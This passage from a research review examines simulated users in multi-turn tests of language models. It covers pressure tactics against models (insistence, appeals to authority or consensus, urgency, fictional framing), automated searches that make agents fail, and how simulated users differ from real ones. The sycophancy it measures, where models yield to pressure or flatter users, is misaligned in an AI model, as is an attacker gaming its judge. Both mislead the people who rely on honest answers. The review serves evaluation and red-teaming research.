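Other results on timing are mixed. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84.0% of the concessions still present at the last turn had first appeared right after the first push. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of sycophantic failures came after the target's first reply, with the largest share in the fifth and last reply. The difference is partly due to counting, because Pulipaka and colleagues' judge quotes the clearest failure in a conversation, which may come well after the first one. But their simulated users also introduce new considerations, while Yang and colleagues' script mostly repeats itself, and a claim that a target has already resisted may be no harder to resist when repeated.

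Archiwaranguprok and colleagues give the simulated user an ordinary reason for seeking help and a hidden goal of making the target fail. They also give it an aim for certain turns, such as disputing the last reply or revealing an important fact, but don't script the wording. In one scenario, a learner choosing between a design course and a programming course presses the target for a direct recommendation. At the third turn, the learner might mention that the enrolment deadline is close. The target passes if it still invites the learner to weigh the options.

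The researchers took 809 such criteria from 26 benchmarks. Each criterion had three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, and all ten targets faced every version, for a total of 48,540 conversations. Targets showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1%. The majority of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed.

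A target can fail a test without giving up a position, so the tests outside the 53.1% may not all have failed because of pressure. Some of the criteria concern other faults, such as inventing facts or discriminating in hiring. And a target that picks the programming course as soon as the learner asks fails without ever having taken a position. Running the same scenarios without the hidden goal would show how many of the failures the pressure caused.

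### A search that has to stay plausible

Sharma and colleagues give the simulated user the most freedom over tactics. They target agents that handle tasks such as flight bookings and shop orders, and their simulated users are difficult customers who really want the task done. A planner, itself a language model, decides what the user will do at each turn, and a separate step puts this into words. An automated search changes only the planner's instructions. It tries several versions, keeps the most damaging, and has a language model read the conversations and revise those instructions. Each task is limited to 20 conversations.

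An unrestricted search would find trivial ways to make the agent fail, such as withholding the booking date. Sharma and colleagues therefore require the user to supply all the information that the task needs. Language models also judge whether the user is natural, consistent, not obstructive, not excessively repetitive, and still pursuing the original goal. A conversation that fails any of these checks is invalid. The score for each conversation is

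$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta\,(1-C),$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if the agent completes part $j$ of the task, $m$ is the number of parts, and $C$ is 1 if the conversation is valid. With $\beta = 5$, a valid conversation scores between −1 and 0, and an invalid one between −6 and −5. No amount of damage can make up for a breach of the rule. Even a set of instructions that produces one invalid conversation in ten loses 0.5 on average, as much as if the agent had completed another half of the task every time.

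The table shows how likely Gemini 3.8 Flash was to succeed in all four attempts at a task. The "hand-designed" figures are for the most damaging of four difficult users that other researchers devised.

| Tasks | Ordinary user | Hand-designed user | User found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWOZ) | 91.6% | 16.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail (τ-bench) | 32.0% | 14.4% | 10.0% |
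| Airline (τ-bench) | 24.4% | 15.6% | 7.6% |

The search did best on the retail and airline tasks. On MultiWOZ, a hand-designed user who asks for unavailable services did far more damage than the search against all three agents. Sharma and colleagues point out that this user strayed from its goal more often. That holds for two of the agents, where 80% and 84% of its first attempts were valid, but against Gemini 98% were valid, and the success figures exclude invalid conversations anyway. So the search missed a tactic that people had already thought of, much as AutoDAN-Turbo stalled while its library still lacked techniques from published papers.

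These agents lost track of a task rather than giving up a value, but the plausibility rule could carry over to tests of values, where it would keep the attacker from relying on ciphers or forged reasoning that no ordinary user would send. The rule could also screen out new tactics, because a judge deciding what seems natural may reject an approach for being unfamiliar. The private redefinition of "excellent" could well fail such a check. The ban on excessive repetition might even exclude plain insistence, which worked as well as the average scripted appeal in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

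### When a stronger model plays the user

Each study counts a different kind of failure, so the success rates can't show whether more freedom makes a simulated user more effective. Pulipaka and colleagues ran a narrower test that kept the scenarios the same and changed the model playing the user.

They measured sycophancy and failures of Calibrated Validation (CV). CV requires a reply to acknowledge the user's feelings, circumstances and choices accurately and respectfully. A target fails on CV if it ignores or distorts what the user has shared, or overrides the user's decision. For example, if the user admits to being terrified of hurting the friend who wrote the poem, a target that replies only with a list of the poem's faults has kept its position but failed on CV.

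Reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. With ordinary instructions, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios and 5.5% of the CV scenarios. After the researchers instructed it to put accuracy first, its failure rate fell to 7.4% on the sycophancy scenarios but rose to 41.8% on the CV scenarios.

For the test, three models took turns playing the user in 100 scenarios of each kind. The table shows the share of scenarios that each target failed, with the weakest simulated user on the left and the strongest on the right.

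| Target and measure | DeepSeek V4 Flash as user | Gemma 4 26B as user | GPT-6 Astra as user |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sycophancy | 42% | 38% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | 67% | 70% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3, sycophancy | 57% | 62% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, CV | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, CV | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3, CV | 10% | 12% | 31% |

The sycophancy rates barely changed. Each has a margin of error of about ten points, so the small rises for Gemini and GLM could be due to chance, though a modest real effect is also possible. But the CV failures rose steeply for all three targets.

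Pulipaka and colleagues examined 28 CV scenarios that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed with the weakest simulated user and failed with the strongest, GPT-6 Astra. Astra raised the personal stakes, repeated painful feelings over several turns, slipped an accusation of malice into a factual question, and pressed for blunt verdicts on other people. The weakest user asked cleaner, more analytical questions, which a target focused on accuracy could answer well.

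This suggests that a stronger attacker matters when success depends on details it has to work out during the conversation. In the sycophancy scenarios, many of those details were already in the plan, which specified the arguments and pressure available for each message. Another model had criticised the plan over five rounds. The researchers had also written two scenarios for each slot and preferred the one that a test model failed. The simulated user had instructions to follow the plan and invent no new facts, so a more capable model had little room to improve on it.

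The ban on inventing facts also makes the target's responses easier to judge. If the simulated user could make up a convincing study, the target might be right to change its mind, and the judge would have trouble deciding whether the target had given in to pressure. But the ban keeps a strong attacker from using what may be one of its best tactics.

The comparison between the two measures is also flawed, because the targets had ordinary instructions in the sycophancy scenarios but were told to put accuracy first in the CV scenarios. Each target was therefore tested where it was already prone to fail. Nobody tested the stronger users on sycophancy against targets told to put accuracy first, which were much harder to persuade. A better attacker would seem to have the most to gain there, since even the weakest user succeeds so often against a target with ordinary instructions.

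A developer might also find more failures by running a weak simulated user again, because a model that passes a scenario once can fail it the next time. When Pulipaka and colleagues repeated 100 sycophancy scenarios three times with the same simulated user, 38% to 51% of the scenarios, depending on the target model, produced a failure in some runs and a pass in others.

### Where the tactics came from

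Yang and colleagues' script could use only what was on its list. Deng and colleagues' simulated users could choose their own arguments, but the researchers had set the emotional strategy for each phase and taken the personas from existing conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios, including the aims of particular turns. The model had no list of tactics to depart from. The deadline in the example about the two courses is the same appeal to urgency as the one in the poem example.

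Pulipaka and colleagues gave the model that wrote their sycophancy scenarios thirteen sketches of familiar pressure, such as presenting disagreement as unkind, passing on somebody else's preferred answer, or stretching the target's earlier words into an endorsement. They report that the finished scenarios often blend these patterns or depart from them. But the departures arose while a model was planning the scenarios, before any simulated user had sent a message. They are also weak evidence of novelty, because the researchers chose the sketches to make the scenarios varied, not to cover every known tactic.

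GPT-6 Astra, acting as the user, comes closest to improvising during a conversation, but its tactics look familiar. When it slips an accusation into a factual question, it treats a disputed claim as settled, a tactic found in both the thirteen sketches and Yang and colleagues' list of fallacies.

Sharma and colleagues argue that their search can find behaviour that human designers might not have anticipated. But the changes they give as examples are all things that difficult customers do: revealing information later, pressing the agent on unresolved requirements, and asking for corrections after a mistake.

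Pulipaka and colleagues' test with different simulated users would be a good place to look for new tactics, because it produced about 1,800 conversations and all three users worked from the same plans. If GPT-6 Astra's messages fell outside the thirteen sketches and Yang and colleagues' list more often than the weaker users' messages did, that would be some evidence that a more capable attacker departs from its assigned tactics even when its instructions discourage doing so.

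### Extending the evidence from jailbreaks

None of these five studies uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to shift a model's values or persona. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but they only revise instructions, and their attacker tries to make tasks fail. Predictions about what an attacker trained to shift values or persona would do therefore rely on evidence from jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are different tasks.

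Some of that evidence may not apply here. Tava's attackers came to rely on hypothetical framing. If a user asked for a story in which a character praises a poem the model had judged weak, the model could write "excellent" without changing its assessment or lying. A careful judge would give the attacker no credit for this, so training might not favour fiction at all. Authority claims nearly disappeared in Tava's runs, but in Yang and colleagues' experiment they worked about as well as plain insistence.

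Training might also push the attacker less strongly towards a single tactic. Suppose half of an attacker's messages say that everyone else agrees and succeed 17.4% of the time, while the other half just repeat the claim and succeed 15.0% of the time. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, their average advantages would be about +0.03 and −0.03. The difference between them is roughly a quarter of the difference between the short story and the professor of ethics in the earlier example. The attacker could still drift towards the more successful appeal, but more slowly.

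An attacker that could also choose the subject would have much more to gain from that choice than from its choice of tactic. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, moving from well-known facts to personal choices raised the success rate from 1.3% to 77.0%, while no change of tactic raised it by more than about eight points. A trained attacker might therefore narrow its subjects first, as the Capital One search did when it drifted towards medical requests, and could earn a high reward by asking models to endorse personal choices such as taking warm baths.

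An experiment on tactics would have to fix the subject and the target's starting position, and reward only concessions made without a good reason. Pulipaka and colleagues' judge is meant to distinguish these from justified concessions, but they warn against using it as a reward because a model trained on its scores would learn to satisfy the judge's interpretation of ten rules. An attacker trained this way might likewise learn to elicit replies that the judge would score as sycophantic but a person would consider ordinary politeness. People would therefore need to read its successful conversations before concluding that it had found a new way to make a model change its position.

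## How simulated users differ from real ones

Researchers told the simulated users in the last section to pressure their targets. Some real users also pressure deployed models, but without intending to attack them. They may be confused, impatient or upset, or they may just keep asking. If simulated users behave differently from these people, a model could resist pressure in a test and still yield to it in real use. Researchers have mostly compared simulated and real users on ordinary tasks, such as returning a purchase or writing code.

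### The same customers played by people and by models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. It uses 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, which Sharma and colleagues also used. Each task gives a customer a goal and some constraints, and an agent has to look up and change records without breaking the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer. The study recruited 451 people to play the same customers, with three conversations per task, and compared them with 31 models in that role. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

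The study measured four aspects of customers' behaviour: how they write, how much information they give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when something goes wrong. The models were generally wordier, more polite and less accusatory than people. The table shows the share of messages with certain features when people played the customer and when GPT-4o did.

| Feature of the message | People | GPT-4o |
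|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite expressions | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressions of doubt | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one conversation, the agent pulled up the wrong booking. The person playing the customer answered "No" and then repeated that it was the wrong booking. GPT-4o, playing the customer in the same task, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add bags to the wrong one.

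To score a simulator on a feature, the researchers compare its rate $M$ with the human rate $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H} \times 100.$$

A simulator scores 100 on a behavior if it shows that behavior at the same rate as real users. GPT-4o scores about 48 for polite expressions and 7 for very short messages. These scores are averaged within each of four dimensions. The overall score combines the four dimensions with two other measures: whether agents succeed as often with the simulator as with people, and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The best simulator scored 76.0 overall, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

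The gap between simulated and real users varied a lot by dimension. GPT-5.1 scored 88 for its reactions to errors, close to the human score of 94, but 47 for its writing style, where people scored 87. The reactions score is the least reliable of the four, because the program that produced it looks for emotional or accusatory words anywhere in a conversation, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

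### Why agents did better with simulated customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulated customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues say that simulators create an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and never show real frustration. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test which of these differences affected the success rate.

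Another of their results suggests that impatience may not be the main cause. The benchmark records a success if the company's database ends up in the expected state. When a conversation with a person failed this check, the person still considered the task successful 70.6% of the time. Many of these people had presumably missed a detail in their instructions or accepted an outcome that the benchmark doesn't allow for. A simulated user that keeps track of every detail would make fewer such mistakes. If so, the agent did worse with people partly because they were less careful, and real customers who know what they bought might not make the same mistakes.

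The people were also playing a part, with no money of their own at stake. Before the comparison, a language model screened their conversations and rejected those in which the person hadn't made a reasonable effort to follow the instructions. That probably removed some careless work, but may also have removed people who got fed up and quit, the kind of user this section is about.

With each of the four simulators that other teams had trained to act like users, agents succeeded less often than with human users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the simulators' trouble following the task. One simulator sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. An agent can therefore fail because its simulated customer is confusing, so a low success rate doesn't show that the simulator is more realistic or that the agent would also fail with a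 real customer.

### Comparing the whole range of behaviour

The Dice score compares averages, which can match even when simulated users behave differently from real ones. If one person in seven is polite in every message and the rest never are, a simulator that is polite in one message out of seven will get a perfect score without resembling either kind of person. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the mix of behaviours instead.

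The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using a chatbot. For each one, a simulator received a short description of what the user wanted and held a new conversation with an assistant. Another model then described the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation, covering requests, responses to the assistant, background information, style and the function of each message. They turned these descriptions into embeddings and sorted them into 500 clusters, each representing a way of behaving.

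If $P(c)$ is the share of real conversations in cluster $c$ and $Q(c)$ is the share of simulated ones, the gap between them is

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)},$$

where $M(c)$ is the average of the two shares. This is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and it is 0 when the two mixes are identical.

Suppose a model has refused to write a flattering note about a weak poem. Among real users, 50% repeat the demand in a few words, 40% argue, and 10% thank the model and leave. Among simulated users, 10% repeat the demand, 40% argue, and 50% thank the model and leave. The simulated users argue as often as real ones, but they repeat the demand much less often and leave politely much more often. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two groups, using natural logarithms, is about 0.15, where 0 means the mixes of responses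 are identical and 0.69 means they have nothing in common.

Mehri and colleagues also compared real users with other real users from the same log who wanted similar things, and found a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users among the general-purpose models, but its divergences were 0.246 and 0.466. Some of that gap may exist because the people in WildChat had talked to older chatbots, which probably gave them more to complain about than the newer model that answered the simulated users. The comparison between real users doesn't account for this difference, because both groups came from the same log.

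The descriptions of behaviour were essential. When Mehri and colleagues skipped them and compared embeddings of the conversations themselves, every simulator looked close to real users, because the simulated users wanted the same things as the real ones and so talked about the same subjects. Studies of attackers have the same problem when they measure variety by embedding distance.

For one simulator and one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding, the team worked out which behaviours the simulator captured, missed and invented. They sorted clusters by the ratio of real to simulated conversations and extracted the terms most typical of each group:

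- The simulator captured requests for alternatives, rejections of proposed solutions, and corrections of the assistant's errors.
- It missed terse messages, purely transactional exchanges and commands given with authority.
- It invented a surplus of enthusiasm, thanks, greetings and farewells.

The Gemini simulator pushed back on the assistant, but more pleasantly than people do. Gemini was one of the two general-purpose models closest to real users on coding, so weaker simulators may miss some of the behaviours it captured.

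Using several simulators helps only partly, because many of them behave alike. Randomly assigning each conversation to Gemini or GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence on coding to 0.226, which is still about eight times the figure for real users.

### Telling a simulator to act like a person

Telling an overly polite simulator to be less polite can make other parts of its behavior less realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt, push back, and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But messages expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and emotional messages fell from 1.3% to 0.7% despite the instruction to show frustration. The simulator's overall score dropped from 70.9 to 64.6.

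In *AUTOSIM*, Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026) tested more ways of changing the instructions. Their simulator plays someone using a conversational search system. By default it wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen simulated message a higher "simulated" score than a randomly chosen real one. The AUC was 0.88 for the default simulator, where 0.5 is chance.

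Three methods brought the length of simulated messages close to the human average: a one-line instruction to be brief, an automated loop that kept revising the instructions, and examples of real messages to imitate. None brought the AUC much below 0.85. The loop cut messages to 11 words, but it raised the share of polite ones from 21% to 39%, compared with 12% of real messages. With examples to imitate, the simulator averaged 12.3 words and the AUC was 0.94. A short message can still contain a request a person wouldn't make or context a person would leave out.

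Changing the model's weights worked much better. After a small open model trained on real messages, the AUC fell to 0.45, about chance. Three people also read pairs of full dialogues, one real and one simulated, and tried to pick out the simulated one. Each was right in at least 28 of 30 cases with the default simulator, but in only 4 to 11 of 30 with the retrained one. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that people can't tell the retrained simulator from a real user. But guessing would give about 15 correct answers, so the person who got only 4 had probably noticed a difference and mistaken the simulated dialogues for the real ones.

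The "real users" here are also stand-ins, because the organisers of a search competition wrote their messages. The retrained simulator may therefore have learned how organisers imagine a user. Special training doesn't always help either, and a simulator that behaves realistically in one setting may do badly in another. The specially trained simulator HumanLM-opinion matched Gemini 3.1 Pro on Mehri and colleagues' coding test but scored only 46.9 out of 100 in Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study.

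More realistic messages changed the evaluation's results. On one set of difficult questions, real users' queries found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those cases, the default simulator's queries still found something relevant 57% of the time, compared with 14% for the retrained simulator. Testing with the default simulator therefore missed many of the search system's failures. Yet when the researchers used a model to rank search systems by quality, its ranking agreed fairly well with that of human assessors, regardless of how realistic the simulated user was. A developer could therefore use a crude simulator to choose the better of two systems but badly misjudge how often that system would fail.

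### How a replay departs from the original session

A simulator can also imitate one particular person. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) starts from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like apps, games and designs. A model reads a session and writes a profile of the user that covers their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. The simulator then plays this person with a new agent. Because the new agent may behave quite differently from the original, the simulator has to adapt to it while keeping the real user's goal and requirements.

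In practice, the simulated users departed from the originals in several ways. The table gives examples from replays that the researchers hadn't tampered with.

| Departure | The real user | The simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Changed goal | Wanted a music app, then a free-calling app | Gave up on both and asked for a calculator |
| Dropped requirement | Kept asking for an 8K image | Noticed the image was much smaller and accepted it |
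| Did the agent's work | Reported that a display wasn't updating | Named the faulty code and supplied a fix |
| Early disclosure | Chose a Mexican voice after trouble with a Colombian one | Asked for the Mexican voice straight away |
| Loose approval | Asked for a logo and a banner | Said "perfect" to image files from one agent and to bare instructions from another |

In the first two rows, the simulated user stops insisting on something. Real users give up too, but the person who wanted the calling app just replied "ok" when the agent said it couldn't build it, and didn't invent a substitute. Some departures are harder to judge. In another replay, the simulated user picked a different topic for a video channel, which the researchers count as a change of goal. But the real user had picked from the first agent's suggestions, and the new agent suggested different topics, so the real user might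 have chosen differently too.

Real users are often angry about something the assistant can fix, but a simulated user's anger may be written into their profile. If the original agent did bad work, the user may have been annoyed by the end of the session, and the profile may then describe them as a distrustful person. The simulated user stays dissatisfied even when the new agent does everything right, so the agent has no way to calm them down. Deng and colleagues' simulated users could have the same problem, since their personas also came from existing conversations.

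Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then introduced ten faults, including these departures, to test whether methods for evaluating simulators would detect them. Three earlier sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten. None detected when a simulated user favoured one agent, and their combined scores were higher for users who approved broken work than for normal ones. The team's own measures detected all ten, but the team had also designed the faults.

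Even these measures could be misleading. The simulator had been sending more messages than people do, so when the researchers cut replays short, the simulated users looked more like real ones on average, even though they had been stopped before they could inspect the work.

The team also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator whose feedback best reproduced real users' ranking of agents scored 57 out of 100 on ranking and 74 on faithfulness to individual users. The most faithful simulator scored 84 on faithfulness but only 42 on ranking. A study therefore needs to report both scores, since a simulator can do well on one and poorly on the other.

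### Pressure from people who aren't attacking

Real users seem to pressure assistants more plainly than simulated ones do. In the session excerpts that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues print, one user reports a fault with "it got hit with a problem fix it" and, six messages later, says that the new version isn't compatible. Another swears at the prospect of having to edit files. Both are impatient, but neither is asking the agent to abandon a position. They want something that works, and the right response is to fix the problem.

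A third user applies pressure closer to what sycophancy tests try to imitate. This beginner wants to make money from a video channel within two months, using only free tools. After the agent's first suggestion, the user asks for something more interesting and "not advice like of that which demotivates". Nobody planned this as an attack, but it gives the agent a reason to hold back an honest warning about the user's chances. The researchers chose these excerpts to illustrate other points, so the excerpts don't show how common such requests are.

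*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compares real users with simulated ones. The researchers recruited 146 people, who held 2,124 conversations with assistants about travel, recipes, gifts and learning new skills, and generated 1,856 conversations with simulated users. The simulated users gave purely positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6%. Most people (71.7%) gave no feedback, and about 3.3% gave some negative feedback. The researchers classified only three of the human conversations (0.14%) as impolite.

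Open hostility was therefore very rare among these people, and the same seems true of Zhou, Sun and colleagues' participants, who used emotional words in 1.3% of their messages on the 50 tasks mentioned above. GPT-5-mini with its ordinary instructions had the same rate, so on this crude measure the simulator didn't show too little emotion. But researchers had assigned both groups of people their tasks, and people with a real cancelled flight or a real dispute with a friend would probably get upset more often. Even a 3.3% rate of negative feedback would mean 33,000 such conversations in every million.

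Mehri and colleagues used a log of people pursuing their own aims, and many of the terse commands that their simulator missed may have been impatient. They don't report how many of those users were angry or kept repeating a demand after the assistant refused it, though both could be counted from the log.

Even research about frustration often uses frustration generated by machines. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight models that take spoken input, and all of them kept performing well when the user's words expressed mild frustration. However, one language model rewrote all the scripts, and a commercial speech program read them aloud. The tasks were also single requests with answers that could be scored objectively, so the user could not keep pressing after an answer they disliked.

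### From cooperative customers to difficult ones

Almost all the simulators in these studies played ordinary customers, with no instructions to pressure anyone, so the studies don't show that adversarial simulated users are also too gentle. Pulipaka and colleagues' strongest simulated user was far from gentle, so a model that is too polite when playing a customer returning a suitcase may be quite harsh when instructed to be.

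An adversarial simulator could even be harder on the target than real people are. A person who wants the flattering note might write "just say its excellent" three times. A simulated user might mention the deadline, the professor and the friend's fragile confidence in one well-organised paragraph. It isn't obvious which would work better, because the simulated user's version gives the model more reasons to give in but also more to argue with. Yang and colleagues found that plain insistence worked about as well as insistence with an added appeal, but their script doesn't sound much like a person either, since in most conditions the user opened all three pushes with the same sentence.

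The findings apply more directly to how researchers check adversarial simulators. Sharma and colleagues, for example, rely on language models to judge whether a simulated customer seems natural. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by more than half the length of the scale. That question was about agents, so the error may not be the same for customers. But a judge that finds polished prose natural might well accept a wordy, courteous customer and reject a terse one. Sharma and colleagues would then be searching for damaging behaviour among users who are rare in practice, and people would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

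Mehri and colleagues' method could test adversarial simulators with few changes. Researchers would select conversations in which a real user objected after the assistant refused a request or stated a view, and have simulated users continue from the same point. They would describe and cluster only the messages after that point. Real users with similar disagreements would again provide the baseline. Because the assistant's next replies affect what users do, the researchers would have to use the same assistant for both groups or compare only the first message each user sends after that point.

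This would also measure novelty against what ordinary people do. A cluster made up almost entirely of simulated messages would contain tactics that real users rarely try, and somebody could identify those tactics by reading the messages. In the coding conversations, the behaviours that set the simulator apart in this way were mostly thanks and goodbyes. A simulator told to apply pressure might produce something more interesting, such as agreeing that "excellent" will mean "unfinished", or just longer and more polite versions of what people already say.
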